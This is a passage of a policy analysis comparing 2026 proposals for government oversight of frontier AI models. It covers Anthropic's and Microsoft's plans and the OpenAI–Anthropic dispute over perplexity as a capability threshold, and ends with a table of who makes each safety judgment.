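Anthropic has proposed stronger government powers, but not consistently. In June it called for government to have the authority to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). The Institute for Security and Technology compares that plan to the FAA, because government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

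The draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress by October was weaker. Evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Drug companies have to prove that a product is safe before selling it, but this draft would put the burden of proof on officials, who would have to get much of their evidence from the company. Safety advocates also objected that the draft would override some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

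In November Dario Amodei outlined a tougher plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would give testers far more time than METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Large developers can afford such rules more easily than small ones can, but a company trying to capture its regulator would not usually start by proposing that the regulator have the power to stop the company's own training runs. The plan was an outline for legislation, not yet a bill.

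Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), dated December, goes further than OpenAI did in June. It calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and for a debate about putting the most dangerous abilities off limits. Microsoft wants industry's expertise in the process from the start, with governments keeping authority over the requirements. So even companies that build or sell frontier models have largely stopped claiming that their knowledge entitles them to decide alone.

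### Federally funded research centres

The Federation of American Scientists proposes changing only the NSA's cyber assessments under Executive Order 14409. The Defense Department would have research centres it already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess models against the standard. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money because their contracts restrict outside work. Agencies with access to the secret evidence would still make the final decision.

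The centres could catch mistakes in the NSA's benchmark, but they would be more independent of developers than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays them, so they might hesitate to tell it that the benchmark was poor.

The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models. In June, officials objected to one of the companies that Anthropic had given access to Mythos. With public criteria, both sides could have argued about whether that company met them.

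### The argument over perplexity

All these plans need a way to measure what a model can do, and the leading developers disagree about that too. On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

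Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word or word fragment at a time and gives a probability to each possible next word. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N words that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N]

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. If a model gave the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely words.

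The measure has advantages for a regulator. It takes little computation, needs no experts to grade answers, and has no borderline cases for a company to interpret in its own favour. It also tends to fall steadily as companies train larger models on more text, so a regulator can use it to track progress after a model has reached the top score on an ordinary test.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A model trained this way, with rewards for completing tasks, can become much better at writing software or breaking into networks without getting any better at predicting text, so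 a limit on perplexity would leave companies free to increase those abilities. The compute threshold in California's SB 1047 had a similar flaw and would probably have missed o1-mini.

Perplexity would be an especially poor guide to misuse because it averages over a whole body of text. A model that had lost most of its dangerous knowledge of virology might score almost the same as one that had kept it. Comparing models with people is also difficult. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that even fairly small models of the time beat people at predicting the next word. Those models were far worse than people at planning an experiment or an attack, so achieving a lower perplexity than people is little evidence that a model has become dangerous.

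OpenAI and Anthropic both know their own models well, but they chose different measures. Each may also prefer a measure that suits its own way of building models. A regulator could ask every company to criticise the others' proposed tests, because competitors have the skill and the motive to find flaws. The regulator would still need enough expertise to tell which criticisms were right.

### Who would make each judgment

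Nearly all of these plans have someone outside the company help measure the model's abilities and test safeguards. They differ most over who decides how much risk is acceptable.

| Arrangement | What can the model do? | How much uplift does it give an attacker? | How well do the safeguards hold? | How much risk is acceptable? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developer tests, licensed verifier reviews | Developer estimates, licensed verifier reviews | Licensed verifier assesses | The law says benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk, and the verifier applies this | The developer hires the firm that makes the value judgment |
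| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Developer and embedded federal examiners | Defence, intelligence and health agencies contribute | Embedded examiners test | Agencies set hazard levels | Hazard levels may go out of date before the agencies can revise them |
| ARI's blueprint | Government teams test, alongside developers | Developers explain their methods, and government judges whether they are adequate | Government examiners, perhaps with private help later | Federal regulator | Needs a large expert staff, and may lock in excessive caution |
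| OpenAI's June blueprint | Developer and CAISI | CAISI, with help from security agencies | CAISI assesses and recommends changes | Developer, which must explain its decision in public | CAISI can't block a release, and its tests stop mattering if it is late |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developer and unlicensed evaluators | Developer and unlicensed evaluators | Developer and unlicensed evaluators | A court, if the government can show imminent catastrophic risk | Officials have to prove the danger, largely with the company's evidence |
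| Amodei's November plan | Developer and outside testers | Mandatory risk assessments | Outside testers and evaluators inside the company | Government can block risky training | The power to block is hard to use until a law defines how much risk justifies it |
| Federation of American Scientists' plan | Federally funded centres assess cyber ability | Security agencies supply classified knowledge | Not part of the plan | Federal agencies, in secret | Covers only cyber, and the assessors depend on the Defense Department for money |
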